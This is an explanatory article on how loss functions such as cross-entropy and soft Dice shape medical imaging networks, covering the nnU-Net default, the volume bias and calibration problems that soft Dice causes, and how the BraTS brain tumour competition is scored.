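# Training Losses and Clinical Goals in Medical Deep Learning

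## What a loss function is and how one gets chosen

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights from examples. In medicine, an example is usually a scan or a patient record paired with a reference label, which is the answer the network should give, as drawn or assigned by an expert. Researchers have trained such networks to outline tumours, predict radiotherapy doses, clean up noisy scans, draft radiology reports and estimate which patients need treatment.

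In all these tasks, the network learns through a loss function, a formula that compares its output with the reference label and returns a single number, which is larger when the two disagree more. Training makes that number as small as it can, and it cannot find improvements that leave the number unchanged. The loss function therefore serves as the working definition of success. If it misstates the goal, the results will probably disappoint, and Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, blames the people who specified it. Yet designers of medical networks mostly use existing loss functions.

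### How training works

Suppose a network reads a scan and outputs p, an estimated probability that the patient has cancer. The patient does have cancer, and p is 0.30. Training uses this output in a short cycle, which *Challenges for machine learning in clinical translation of big data imaging studies* (Dinsdale, Bluemke and colleagues, 2021) describes in its review of what keeps imaging networks out of hospitals. The loss function scores the output against the label. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with the step size set by the learning rate. The cycle then repeats with other scans.

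A simplified network has one weight, w, and outputs p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). An output of 0.30 corresponds to w = −0.85. The usual loss for this kind of task (formula below) is 1.20 for the patient, and its gradient is −0.70, so raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.5, w increases by 0.35 to −0.50, which raises the output to 0.38 and lowers the loss to 0.97. Training a real network adjusts millions of weights at once in this way.

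Training requires the loss to be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the model's output, so that a gradient exists and gives a useful direction for adjusting the model.

Training a real network also involves averaging the loss over a batch of examples before each step, which Dinsdale and colleagues consider a problem because very different results can have the same average. If ten scans are each scored from 0 to 1, a network that scores 1 on eight easy scans and 0 on two hard ones averages 0.8, the same as a network that scores 0.8 on all ten. A clinician would probably prefer the second network.

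### Cross-entropy and mean squared error

For yes-or-no questions the standard loss is cross-entropy. With y = 1 for a patient who has the disease and y = 0 for one who does not, it is

L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

where log is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms survives for any given patient, so the formula amounts to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A probability of 0.99 on the correct answer costs 0.01, an even split costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Confident mistakes are expensive.

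When the output is a quantity, such as a radiation dose or the brightness of a pixel, the usual choice is mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for item i, yᵢ is the reference value, and n is the number of items. Because errors are squared, an error of 10 adds twenty-five times as much to the loss as an error of 2. A few bad labels can therefore strongly affect the whole model.

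The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) derives losses such as cross-entropy and squared error from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If the network outputs class probabilities, taking the negative logarithm of the likelihood gives cross-entropy. If the labels follow a bell curve of constant width around the prediction, the same step gives squared error. Cross-entropy is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

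Those derivations don't account for what happens to a patient after a mistake. Suppose the network gives a cancer probability of 0.3 to a patient with cancer and 0.7 to a healthy patient. In both cases it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.3, so the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.3 = 1.20 for each. The squared error is also the same, at 0.49. But the first patient may go home with an untreated tumour, while the second may have another scan and a week of worry. *DeepRadiologyNet* (2017), which describes a network for reading CT scans of the head, treats this asymmetry as crucial to medical imaging, since a false alarm can bring unnecessary treatment and cost, while a missed finding can be fatal.

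A designer can restore the asymmetry by multiplying the cancer term by a weight. With a weight of 10, the loss for the missed cancer is 12.0, and the loss for the false alarm is still 1.20. Choosing the weight requires someone to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. The unweighted formula fixes that number at one without anyone having to discuss it.

### Why training cannot use most metrics directly

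A metric is a number used to judge a model, and it need not be differentiable. Most diagnostic metrics start from a threshold, such as flagging every patient whose predicted probability of disease is at least 0.25. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. If 1,000 people are screened and 20 have cancer, a model that flags 18 of the 20 has a sensitivity of 90%. If it does not flag 882 of the other 980, its specificity is also 90%, and the clinic must call back 98 people without cancer along with the 18 who have it.

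Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The ROC curve plots this trade-off at every possible threshold, with sensitivity on one axis and the false alarm rate on the other. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

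Training on sensitivity itself is difficult because it depends on whether each prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose a patient with cancer has a predicted probability of 0.10, and a small change in the weights would raise it to 0.11. The prediction would improve but remain below the 0.25 threshold, so the patient would still not be flagged. Sensitivity would not change, which means its gradient is zero. *Bridging the Gap* (Tsoi, Candon and colleagues, 2020) explains that the step from "not flagged" to "flagged" has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the slope is undefined. Every metric built by counting flags has the same problem.

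The standard way round is a surrogate loss, a differentiable stand-in for the metric. Tsoi and colleagues replace the step with a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

S(p) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(p − τ)))

Here τ is the threshold and k sets the steepness. With τ = 0.25, a prediction of 0.30 counts as a full flag under the real rule. The sigmoid counts it as 0.62 of a flag with k = 10 and 0.99 with k = 100. The steeper curve is closer to the real rule, but training uses the curve's slope, which is nearly zero for predictions far from the threshold when k is large.

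| Steepness k | Value at p = 0.30 | Slope at p = 0.30 | Slope at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.0000002 |

A prediction of 0.05 for a patient who has cancer is the kind of mistake a clinic would most like training to fix, but under the steep curve that patient contributes almost no gradient. The gentle curve keeps the gradient but miscounts the flagged patients. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for smoothed versions of many operations, including sorting and ranking: the closer the smoothed version is to the original, the less useful its gradient.

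The benefit of training on a surrogate varies by metric. Tsoi and colleagues trained networks on a smoothed F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct. On a dataset about salaries, this gave an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.26 for cross-entropy. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, since they averaged results over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas a user of the cross-entropy model could pick the threshold that works best. Training on a smoothed AUC gave an AUC of only 0.57 on a dataset about social gatherings, where cross-entropy reached 0.78. Theory sometimes ties a surrogate to its target, but according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), practitioners mostly use surrogates as rules of thumb and find out by trial and error which ones work.

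### Three reasons that are not clinical

Designers of medical losses usually have the medical context in mind. But *Beyond validation loss* (Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues, 2026) notes that convention, differentiability and the existence of built-in functions often shape the choice too. Each of these considerations has some merit.

Researchers often choose a loss by convention. Dinsdale and colleagues found that most imaging work relies on standard losses, which researchers normally pick because they understand how those losses behave and because the resulting outlines look acceptable. Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the winner the best?*, surveyed entrants to the biomedical imaging competitions of two large 2021 conferences. Among those using deep learning, 39% reported cross-entropy, 26% the soft Dice loss, which measures the overlap between two outlines, and 32%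 a combination of the two. The most common way to develop a method, at 42%, was to read the literature and modify existing work, which spreads existing habits. Dräger and Dunkelau (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Loss Function Variation in Deep Learning for Classification*, call the mindset "dogmatic" and point to papers that give no reason for their choice of loss or don't name the loss at all.

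The argument for using a conventional loss is that it makes network designs easier to compare. *Merging Context Clustering with Visual State Space Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) proposes a new design and trains it on cross-entropy plus the Dice loss "for a fair comparison" with rival designs. This is sound, because if the loss had changed along with the design, a reader could not tell which of them produced the improvement. The argument is much weaker for a team building a tool for a particular clinic, because the team has no rival designs to compare against.

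A loss must be differentiable, as the threshold example showed, but some differentiable losses train networks far more reliably than others. Dräger and Dunkelau trained the same network with different losses on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Cross-entropy reached 78% accuracy, while squared error and absolute error both stuck at 10%, the accuracy of naming the same class every time. The size of the gradient when the network is confidently wrong probably contributes to this gap. If the network gives a cancer a probability of 0.01, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the network's raw score (the number it turns into a probability) has size 0.99. For squared error it is about 0.02, so training does little to correct the worst mistakes.

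The experiment deserves some caution, though. Dräger and Dunkelau also tested the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a loss that equals cross-entropy minus the entropy of the labels. Their labels put all the probability on one class, so that entropy is zero and the two losses are equal. Yet they report 70% for one and 78% for the other. Differences in tuning, code or luck must explain the eight-point gap, and may also explain some of the squared-error collapse.

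Ready-made loss functions save development time. In the survey by Eisenmann and colleagues, 76% of entrants wrote their methods in PyTorch, a software library that supplies the common losses as single commands. The median team spent 80 working hours on development, and almost a third said they had too little time. Ready-made functions also help teams avoid some mistakes. Mistakes in a loss are hard to notice because the program still runs. Paulus and colleagues describe one involving straight-through estimation, a popular trick that keeps the hard step when computing the output and uses the smooth curve only when computing the gradient. If a programmer applies the trick to two quantities separately and then multiplies them, the hard step's zeros re-enter the gradient calculation and can make the gradient zero. The weights then stop changing, with no error message.

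The same work weakens this reason and part of the previous one. In March 2026, Paulus and colleagues released their smoothed operations as drop-in replacements for the standard ones in PyTorch and in JAX, another widely used library. Earlier implementations were scattered across projects and difficult to combine or compare. A team that wants a loss built on thresholds or rankings now has less code to write, although it still has to choose the steepness.

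### Three gaps between the loss and the patient

A network that screens mammograms might be trained with a cross-entropy loss and evaluated with the AUC as its metric. The clinical goal, meaning what the output must achieve in care, might be to find at least 90% of cancers while recalling no more than one healthy woman in ten. The outcome that matters to patients is whether fewer women die of breast cancer. There can be gaps between loss and metric, between metric and clinical goal, and between clinical goal and patient outcome, because the first of each pair can improve without the second improving.

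The gap between loss and metric is the most studied, and it can persist even when training fully minimises the loss. *EXACT* (2022) gives a toy example in which a classifier with a weight and a bias reaches 60% accuracy when cross-entropy is minimised, though other values of the weight and bias reach 80% on the same data. For some time, this mismatch was normal in medical imaging. In *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation*, Eelbode, Bertels and colleagues (2020) reviewed the 2018 proceedings of MICCAI, a leading conference in the field, and found 96 papers that trained a model to outline structures. Of these, 68 judged the result by one of two overlap scores after training on a loss that did not directly optimise either.

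Closing the gap between loss and metric does not help if the metric is wrong. Tsoi and colleagues trained a network to find microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer, in data where only 2.3% of the samples were positive. Their loss was a smoothed version of accuracy, and it agreed almost perfectly with accuracy itself. The network reached 97% accuracy but an F1 score of zero, which means it detected none of the positive samples.

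The mismatch between metric and clinical goal is usually less obvious. Dinsdale and colleagues give the example of a large tumour, whose centre is easy to classify and dominates an overlap score, while the clinician needs the boundary, which hardly affects the score. Researchers often do not explain why they picked a metric. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018) counted 97 different metrics across the competitions it examined and found no justification for the choice in 77% of cases. *MS-DKC* (2026) proposes first listing the ways a model is likely to fail on a given dataset, then choosing metrics that would reveal those failures.

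Optimising hard for a metric that nobody has justified can improve competition scores without solving the underlying problem. Winners told Eisenmann and colleagues that building the metric into the design of the method was among their most important strategies. Organisers reported that 43% of winning algorithms beat the state of the art, but they regarded the underlying problem as solved in only 11% of competitions. Some organisers saw large gains in pixel-level scores with little change in performance on whole cases. Eisenmann and colleagues conclude that much of the effort goes into overfitting to current metrics. The evidence on strategy is mostly the winners' own opinion, since a statistical comparison of winners with other entrants found no significant differences after correction for multiple testing. The organisers' complaints about metrics do not depend on that comparison.

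Whether meeting a clinical goal improves patient outcomes depends largely on factors outside the network. A screening model can find every small cancer and still not help patients if radiologists dismiss its alerts or if the extra cancers it finds would never have caused harm. Kelly and colleagues wrote in 2019, in a passage quoted by Delahunt and colleagues, that no traditional performance measure reflects what matters most to patients, which is whether using the model improves their care. For outlining tasks, *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly says that researchers have to test how even the more careful measures of boundary error relate to the time clinicians spend correcting outlines and to patient outcomes. That evidence comes from observing the model in use, so a better loss cannot supply it.

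## The default loss for outlining organs and tumours

Segmentation means outlining an organ or a tumour on a scan. The network outputs a probability for every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, and software usually turns these probabilities into an outline by keeping the voxels at 0.5 or above. The default loss is the sum of cross-entropy and the soft Dice loss, which measures overlap between the prediction and the reference outline. Networks trained with this loss have won many competitions. This loss works less well when a doctor needs to know how large a lesion is, or how likely the tissue at its edge is to be diseased.

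### The Dice score and its soft version

The Dice score compares the set of voxels in the predicted outline, A, with the set in the reference outline, B:

D = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Suppose an expert marks 100 voxels as tumour, the network marks 80, and 72 voxels are in both sets. The Dice score (D) is 2 × 72/(100 + 80), or 0.80. The Jaccard index (J), also called intersection over union, divides the shared voxels by all the voxels in either outline, which gives 72/108, or 0.67. Since J = D/(2 − D), the two scores always rank a pair of outlines the same way.

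An empty outline has a Dice score of zero, but it would have high accuracy because most of a scan is background. The network that found no microcalcifications had high accuracy for a similar reason.

The soft Dice loss is a differentiable surrogate for this score, with predicted probabilities in place of the yes-or-no voxels:

SD = 1 − 2 · Σ lᵢpᵢ / (Σ lᵢ + Σ pᵢ)

Here lᵢ is 1 if the expert marked voxel i and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the network's probability for that voxel. When every probability is exactly 0 or 1, the loss equals one minus the Dice score.

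Cross-entropy scores each voxel on its own, whereas the gradient of this formula at each voxel also depends on the overall score and the size of the structure. Let T be the denominator and D the current soft Dice score. Raising a voxel's predicted probability lowers the loss at a rate of (2 − D)/T if the voxel is inside the reference outline, and increases it at a rate of D/T if the voxel is outside. At a score of 0.5, a missed voxel counts three times as much as a falsely marked one, and at 0.9 it counts 1.2 times as much. Each voxel also counts for more in a small structure, where T is small.

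### How the sum became the default

The soft Dice loss comes from V-Net, a network for three-dimensional scans that Milletari and colleagues published in 2016, according to the *Loss functions* page of MONAI, an open-source medical imaging library. V-Net's version squares each term in the denominator, while most later software does not.

The sum of soft Dice and cross-entropy spread largely through nnU-Net, a program that configures a segmentation network for each new dataset. Isensee, Petersen and colleagues (2018) built nnU-Net for the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a contest in which one method had to handle ten datasets from different parts of the body without manual adjustment. They weighted the two terms equally and chose their variant of soft Dice "based on past experience". Two features of the contest, both unrelated to how a clinic would use the outlines, explain much of the choice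 of loss. Its rules barred any loss that someone had to tune for each organ, and its leaderboard of Dice scores favoured a loss built on overlap.

The developers have since rewritten the program, but the loss remains a fixed setting. According to the project's documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, nnU-Net adapts the depth of the network and the size of the image blocks to the dataset, and it tests two- and three-dimensional versions to choose between them. The loss is among the parameters that "are not adapted", because the developers had found a configuration that "can simply be used all the time". Users who want another loss have to edit the trainer class, according to the documentation for the first version of nnU-Net. The developers themselves used a different loss for a brain tumour competition.

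Other teams that build on the program inherit the setting. By the project's own count, nine of ten competition winners at the MICCAI conference in 2020 built on it. MONAI provides the same sum as a single command, with both weights set to 1.0 by default. NVIDIA's *An optimized, robust and self-adapting framework for U-Net based medical image segmentation* uses the average of the two parts, which reaches its minimum at the same point as their sum.

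The same library includes alternatives, such as the generalized Wasserstein Dice loss. This loss takes a table of distances between classes, so a designer can penalize confusing two parts of a tumour less than confusing tumour with healthy tissue. Somebody has to fill in that table, whereas the default works without clinical input.

Research benchmarks reinforce the habit. In *U-Bench*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained 100 variants of U-Net, the standard segmentation network, on 20 datasets and tested them on eight more. They used half the cross-entropy plus the soft Dice loss, with different weights on two datasets. They chose this loss because it was common in earlier papers and they wanted to compare designs fairly. The 6,000 hours of training therefore did not show how this loss compares with others. Anyone comparing a new network with those 100 also has a reason to use the same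 loss.

The benchmark also suggests that new network designs may be the wrong place to look for improvements. Over 80% of the variants were not significantly better than the original U-Net on data like their training data. Across a decade of new designs, the Jaccard index of each year's best network rose by only 1% to 2% on average.

### Soft Dice against cross-entropy on six tasks

Changing the loss alone can have a larger effect. Eelbode and colleagues compared losses on six outlining tasks, with datasets ranging from 43 stroke patients to 1,166 colonoscopy images. They first trained each network on cross-entropy until it stopped improving, then continued training with one of the losses being compared, which included cross-entropy. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests each part with a network trained on the other four.

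| Task | Cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy | Soft Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 0.848 | 0.808 | 0.870 |
| Final stroke damage, MRI before treatment | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.362 |
| Stroke core, CT | 0.463 | 0.487 | 0.538 |
| Wisdom tooth, X-ray | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.944 |
| Bowel polyp, colonoscopy | 0.635 | 0.602 | 0.656 |
| White-matter lesions, MRI | 0.672 | 0.492 | 0.712 |

The numbers are average Dice scores. Soft Dice was significantly better than cross-entropy on five of the six tasks, raising the Jaccard index by about 2 to 6 points. The exception was the wisdom teeth, probably because a tooth fills more of its image than a lesion does. Soft Dice also did better on the white-matter lesions with a second network design. Two other overlap-based losses, soft Jaccard and Lovász, did about as well as soft Dice, with no significant difference among the three.

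Soft Dice improved the Hausdorff distance as well as overlap. This distance measures how far apart two outlines are at their worst point. It was 36% shorter on the stroke MRI task and 22% shorter on the stroke CT task, but hardly changed for brain tumours.

Eelbode and colleagues trained with cross-entropy first because it sped up training and made the overlap losses more robust. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for soft Dice as a second stage of training than for soft Dice on its own, and they fit the common practice of using both losses.

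The same experiments included the Tversky loss, a variant of soft Dice that can weight false positives and misses differently. No unequal weighting gave a significantly higher Dice score than equal weighting, and extreme weightings did worse. However, the Dice score itself weights both errors equally, so a comparison by Dice score will tend to favour a loss that does the same. The result therefore doesn't support equal weights where missing part of a tumour is worse than drawing too wide a margin.

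### Why no fixed weighting of cross-entropy reproduces Dice

Cross-entropy neglects small structures. One remedy is to give tumour voxels more weight, but Eelbode and colleagues proved that no fixed weight makes cross-entropy a reliable substitute for Dice. Their proof concerns the score for which weighted cross-entropy is a surrogate. This score is 1 minus a weighted average of the share of the structure that the network missed and the share of the background that it falsely marked.

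Suppose a scan has a million voxels, 100 of them in a lesion, and a network marks the whole lesion along with 10,000 healthy voxels. The network has falsely marked about 1% of the background, so its weighted score is at least about 0.99 whatever the weights. Its Dice score is 200/10,200, or about 0.02. With smaller lesions in larger scans, the gap between the two scores can get arbitrarily close to 1.

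This worst-case result rules out a general guarantee, but a well-chosen weight could still work on a particular dataset. Eelbode and colleagues trained with only one weighting, a common one that gives the structure and the background equal total weight. It did worse than plain cross-entropy on four of the six tasks.

A calculation suggests why. If tumour makes up 1% of the voxels, the recipe penalises a missed tumour voxel 99 times as heavily as a falsely marked healthy one. Minimising the expected loss then pushes the output above 0.5 wherever the chance of tumour exceeds 1%, so the outlines are far too large. At a Dice score of 0.7, the soft Dice gradient implies a ratio of only 1.3 to 0.7, or about 1.9. A weight near 2 might have come much closer to the soft Dice results, but it would still have been a compromise, because the appropriate ratio differs from scan to scan and changes during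 training.

### What soft Dice teaches under uncertainty

The expert's outline is often uncertain. Scans are noisy, edges blur and experts disagree. Sometimes the scan lacks the information needed to draw the outline. Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias of soft Dice optimized*, give the example of predicting how much brain tissue a stroke will kill from a scan taken before treatment. The damage depends on how soon and how completely doctors restore the blood flow, which the scan cannot show.

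Suppose a lesion has 100 voxels that are certainly diseased, surrounded by 100 voxels that are each independently diseased with probability 0.45. The expected volume is 145 voxels. Even a network that has learned these probabilities perfectly must output some value for the uncertain voxels, and the loss determines which value is best.

| Output for each uncertain voxel | Predicted volume | Expected soft Dice score |
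|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.82 |
| 0.45 | 145 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.84 |

In the last row, the outline contains 200 voxels and the true lesion contains about 145, all inside the outline, so the score is 290/345, or about 0.84. Leaving out the uncertain voxels gives 200/245, or about 0.82. The best outline therefore includes them and overstates the expected volume by 38%. The correct probabilities score lower than outputs of 1, so training on soft Dice moves the network's outputs away from those probabilities.

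The gradient explains this preference. For a voxel with probability q of being diseased, it pushes the output up with strength q(2 − D) and down with strength (1 − q)D, where D is the Dice score. The upward push is stronger when q is greater than D/2, so soft Dice drives the output towards 1 for those voxels and towards 0 for the rest. In the example, the threshold is about 0.41. If the probability fell from 0.45 to 0.40, the best outline would go from a large overestimate to a large underestimate, with 100 voxels against an expected 140.

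The tipping point is even lower on a difficult task. If the uncertain region is four times as large as the certain one, the tipping point is 0.31, and the best outline includes many voxels that are probably healthy.

The direction of the error also depends on whether the voxels are independent. Suppose the 100 uncertain voxels are either all diseased or all healthy, as could happen if one blocked artery supplies the whole region. Including them now gives an expected Dice of 0.82, and leaving them out gives 0.85. The best outline therefore has 100 voxels and underestimates the volume, even though each voxel's probability is unchanged. In simulations, Bertels, Robben and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization with soft Dice can lead to a volumetric bias*, found a tipping point of 0.5 for a single uncertain region. The tipping point fell as they divided the region into 4 and then 16 independent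 parts, which made overestimates more common.

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so it has no such tipping point, and its best output for the uncertain voxels is exactly 0.45. The outputs then add up to 145 voxels, the correct expected volume. This advantage is lost if software cuts the map at 0.5 before measuring, because the outline then has only 100 voxels. Eelbode and colleagues noticed that their cross-entropy networks tended to draw structures too small at that threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.41 would give the 200-voxel outline with the best Dice score and leave the probabilities intact for measuring volume. Soft Dice's advantage in their comparison may therefore come partly from the threshold, although changing the threshold would probably not close the whole gap for a network that has learned imperfect probabilities.

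Repeating the calculation with V-Net's squared denominator gives a best output of about 0.50 for the uncertain voxels and a total volume of about 150. The bias is much smaller because the squares remove most of the reward for extreme outputs. Eelbode and colleagues found that the squared version gave slightly lower Dice scores, such as 0.525 against 0.538 on the stroke CT task, and they used the unsquared version in the rest of their experiments.

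Adding cross-entropy to soft Dice, as the default does, helps only when the structure is large. nnU-Net usually trains its three-dimensional networks on blocks of up to 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, or about 2.1 million. If the cross-entropy part is averaged over the block, the 100 uncertain voxels hardly affect it. Raising their outputs from 0.45 to 0.99 lowers the Dice part of the loss by 0.011 and raises the cross-entropy part by 0.00009. The total loss is lowest when their outputs are above 0.99, much as with soft Dice alone. If the uncertain voxels filled 5% of the block, as they might around a large organ with a vague border, the best output would be about 0.56.

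### Errors in measured volume

Bertels and colleagues tested the prediction in 2019 on four of the tasks that Eelbode and colleagues used. They chose the teeth and the brain tumours as tasks with fairly clear answers, and the two stroke tasks as uncertain ones. They trained models of three levels of complexity on either cross-entropy or soft Dice, and compared the sum of the predicted probabilities with the true volume. These are the results for the U-Net, the most complex of the three:

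| Task | Dice, cross-entropy | Dice, soft Dice | Volume error, cross-entropy | Volume error, soft Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom tooth | 0.924 | 0.932 | +9 pixels | −19 pixels |
| Brain tumour | 0.763 | 0.826 | −6.8 ml | −1.9 ml |
| Final stroke damage | 0.177 | 0.343 | −2.9 ml | +13.4 ml |
| Stroke core | 0.454 | 0.527 | −0.9 ml | +5.4 ml |

Soft Dice gave the better Dice score every time, but it overestimated the volume on both stroke tasks, where cross-entropy's average was close to correct. For brain tumours, cross-entropy had the larger error. It significantly underestimated the volume, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of training with cross-entropy when the tumour fills so little of the scan. The theoretical advantage of cross-entropy depends on training that reaches the right probabilities.

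Uncertainty can also come from the network, as the simpler models show. After training on soft Dice, a model that used only each voxel's brightness values overestimated brain tumour volume by 276 ml, a small network overestimated it by 20 ml, and the U-Net had no significant error. As the models got better at recognising tumour, fewer voxels remained uncertain and the bias disappeared. On the stroke tasks, better models reduced the bias but did not remove it, presumably because the scans lack the necessary information.

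These averages can hide errors in individual patients, since overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Eelbode and colleagues measured the absolute volume difference, which avoids this problem. With soft Dice it was 71% larger than with cross-entropy for final stroke damage, about the same for the stroke core, 14% smaller for brain tumours and 31% smaller for white-matter lesions. They conclude that soft Dice was never significantly worse on this measure, but the final stroke damage task had only 43 patients, so even a large difference could miss significance. For the stroke core, cross-entropy removed the average bias without making the typical patient's measurement more accurate.

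Whether the bias matters depends on how the clinic uses the outline. Suppose a stroke unit offers a procedure only to patients with less than 70 ml of dead brain tissue. An overestimate of 5.4 ml would turn a true volume of 66 ml into 71 ml, and the patient would not be offered the procedure. A drug trial that compares average lesion volumes would also be affected, because enrolling more patients does not reduce the bias. A constant bias would cancel out when a doctor compares a patient's successive scans to look for growth, but treatment can blur a tumour's edge and change the bias between visits. If a radiologist will correct the outline by hand, or if the structure has clear edges, the better Dice score probably matters more than an unbiased volume.

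Bertels and colleagues recommend considering cross-entropy when volume matters and the uncertainty of the task is high or unknown. They based this advice on comparisons of each loss on its own. The calculation above suggests that the default sum would have nearly the same bias on small, uncertain lesions as soft Dice alone, but the size of the bias in practice will depend on the dataset.

### Overconfident probabilities

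The same mechanism harms calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated network gives voxels a disease probability of 0.45, about 45% of them should be diseased. Soft Dice pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1.

The 2019 experiments by Bertels and colleagues provide indirect evidence of this. They report cross-entropy on held-out scans, which rises sharply with confident mistakes. On the stroke CT task, it was 0.029 after training on cross-entropy and 0.128 after training on soft Dice. For brain tumours, the figures were 0.012 and 0.027. Cross-entropy also rises when a network is worse at finding the lesion, but the soft Dice networks had higher Dice scores, so misplaced confidence is the more likely explanation. Eelbode and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their example images, where networks trained on overlap losses mostly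 gave outputs close to 1 inside the structure and cross-entropy networks gave a wider range.

Poor calibration limits what a clinic can do with the output. A surgeon might want to see all tissue with at least a 10% chance of being tumour, or a hospital might send the least certain outlines to a second reader. Both uses need intermediate probabilities. If the network gives nearly every voxel a value close to 0 or 1, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 barely moves the outline, and the map shows near-certainty even where experts would disagree.

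Changing the loss is one way to improve calibration. Another is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen on a validation set, before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 moves all the probabilities closer to 0.5. Bertels and colleagues cite earlier work showing that modern networks in general are often poorly calibrated and that temperature scaling can reduce the problem.

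Temperature scaling cannot restore a distinction that training has removed. A network that minimised soft Dice perfectly would output 1 for voxels with a 45% chance of disease and for voxels with a 95% chance, if both were above the tipping point. Rescaling would then give both groups the same new value. Real networks don't reach this minimum and probably keep some of the difference, so temperature scaling can help, but a clinic would need to test it on its own patients.

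### The case for keeping the default

The two parts of the default make up for each other's weaknesses in training. If a block of the scan contains no lesion, the overlap is zero whatever the network predicts, so the basic soft Dice loss is 1 for any outline and removing false alarms does not lower it. MONAI adds 0.00001 to the numerator and the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this hardly helps unless the predictions are already almost empty. Cross-entropy still penalises each false alarm. nnU-Net also makes sure that more than a third of the blocks in each batch contain part of the structure being outlined.

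Soft Dice also corrects confident misses poorly. When a network gives a tumour voxel a probability of 0.01, the gradient of soft Dice with respect to the raw score includes the factor 0.01 × 0.99, so the correction is very small, as with squared error. Cross-entropy keeps a large gradient for such mistakes and can correct voxels that soft Dice would largely leave wrong, while soft Dice keeps the background from dominating the result. A designer who dropped either term to improve volumes or outlines would lose some protection against these problems.

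The default also has a long record of working on new data. Helmholtz's *nnU-Net* page lists first places in 33 of 55 tasks across 23 competitions. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 methods on six datasets and found that most of the newer ones did not surpass the original nnU-Net from 2018. On kidney tumours, for example, the original averaged a Dice score of 86.0%. Two well-known newer networks, SwinUNETR and nnFormer, scored 81.3% and 75.9%, while MedNeXt reached 88.3% but took more than seven times as long to train.

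This record is stronger evidence for the whole nnU-Net package than for its loss. nnU-Net also standardises how it prepares scans, varies the training images and combines predictions, and the 2024 benchmark compared networks and software frameworks without testing different losses. nnU-Net's developers ran that benchmark, although they tested a rival framework with the same network design and identical data splits, and nnU-Net won on five of six datasets. It is fair to conclude that the default loss is good enough to support excellent Dice scores on very different organs without tuning. That reliability is useful to a hospital team without a specialist in loss functions.

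A team that needs volumes can keep the default loss and correct the predicted volumes afterwards. Bertels and colleagues suggest checking predicted volumes separately from the Dice score and recalibrating them if necessary. The team could compare predicted and true volumes in a validation set, estimate how the error changes with lesion size, and adjust later measurements accordingly. They would need to recheck the correction after a change of scanner or patient group, because the bias depends on how uncertain the new scans are.

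## Brain tumour outlines: competition scores and radiologists' ratings

The Brain Tumor Segmentation Challenge (BraTS) is a yearly competition in outlining brain tumours on MRI scans. nnU-Net won in 2020 after its developers tailored it closely to the scoring rules. They then advised against using part of their method in hospitals. In 2021, another group tried to train networks to reflect radiologists' opinions instead, but radiologists could hardly tell the resulting outlines from those of networks trained with the default loss.

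### Three regions of equal weight

In 2020 BraTS covered gliomas, a common kind of malignant brain tumour. Its reference labels divide each tumour into three kinds of tissue. The first is enhancing tumour, which lights up after an injection of contrast agent. The second is dead tissue (necrosis) and tumour that does not light up, and the third is the swelling around them. The competition scores entries on three overlapping regions built from these labels: the enhancing tumour alone, the tumour core (enhancing tumour plus the second label), and the whole tumour (the core plus the swelling).

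BraTS gives each region a Dice score and an HD95, a version of the Hausdorff distance that excludes the largest 5% of boundary errors. For every patient, it ranks all entrants on each of these six numbers, and it then averages the ranks (Isensee, Jäger and colleagues, 2020, *nnU-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation*). The final score runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

Each region therefore counts for a third of the result, but the regions are not equally important to doctors. Surgeons usually aim to remove the enhancing tumour, and new enhancement after treatment can mean that the cancer has returned. The outer edge of the swelling rarely matters as much. Ranks also don't reflect the size of an improvement. A team can overtake as many rivals by raising its whole-tumour Dice score from 0.92 to 0.93 as by finding an enhancing tumour that its network had missed.

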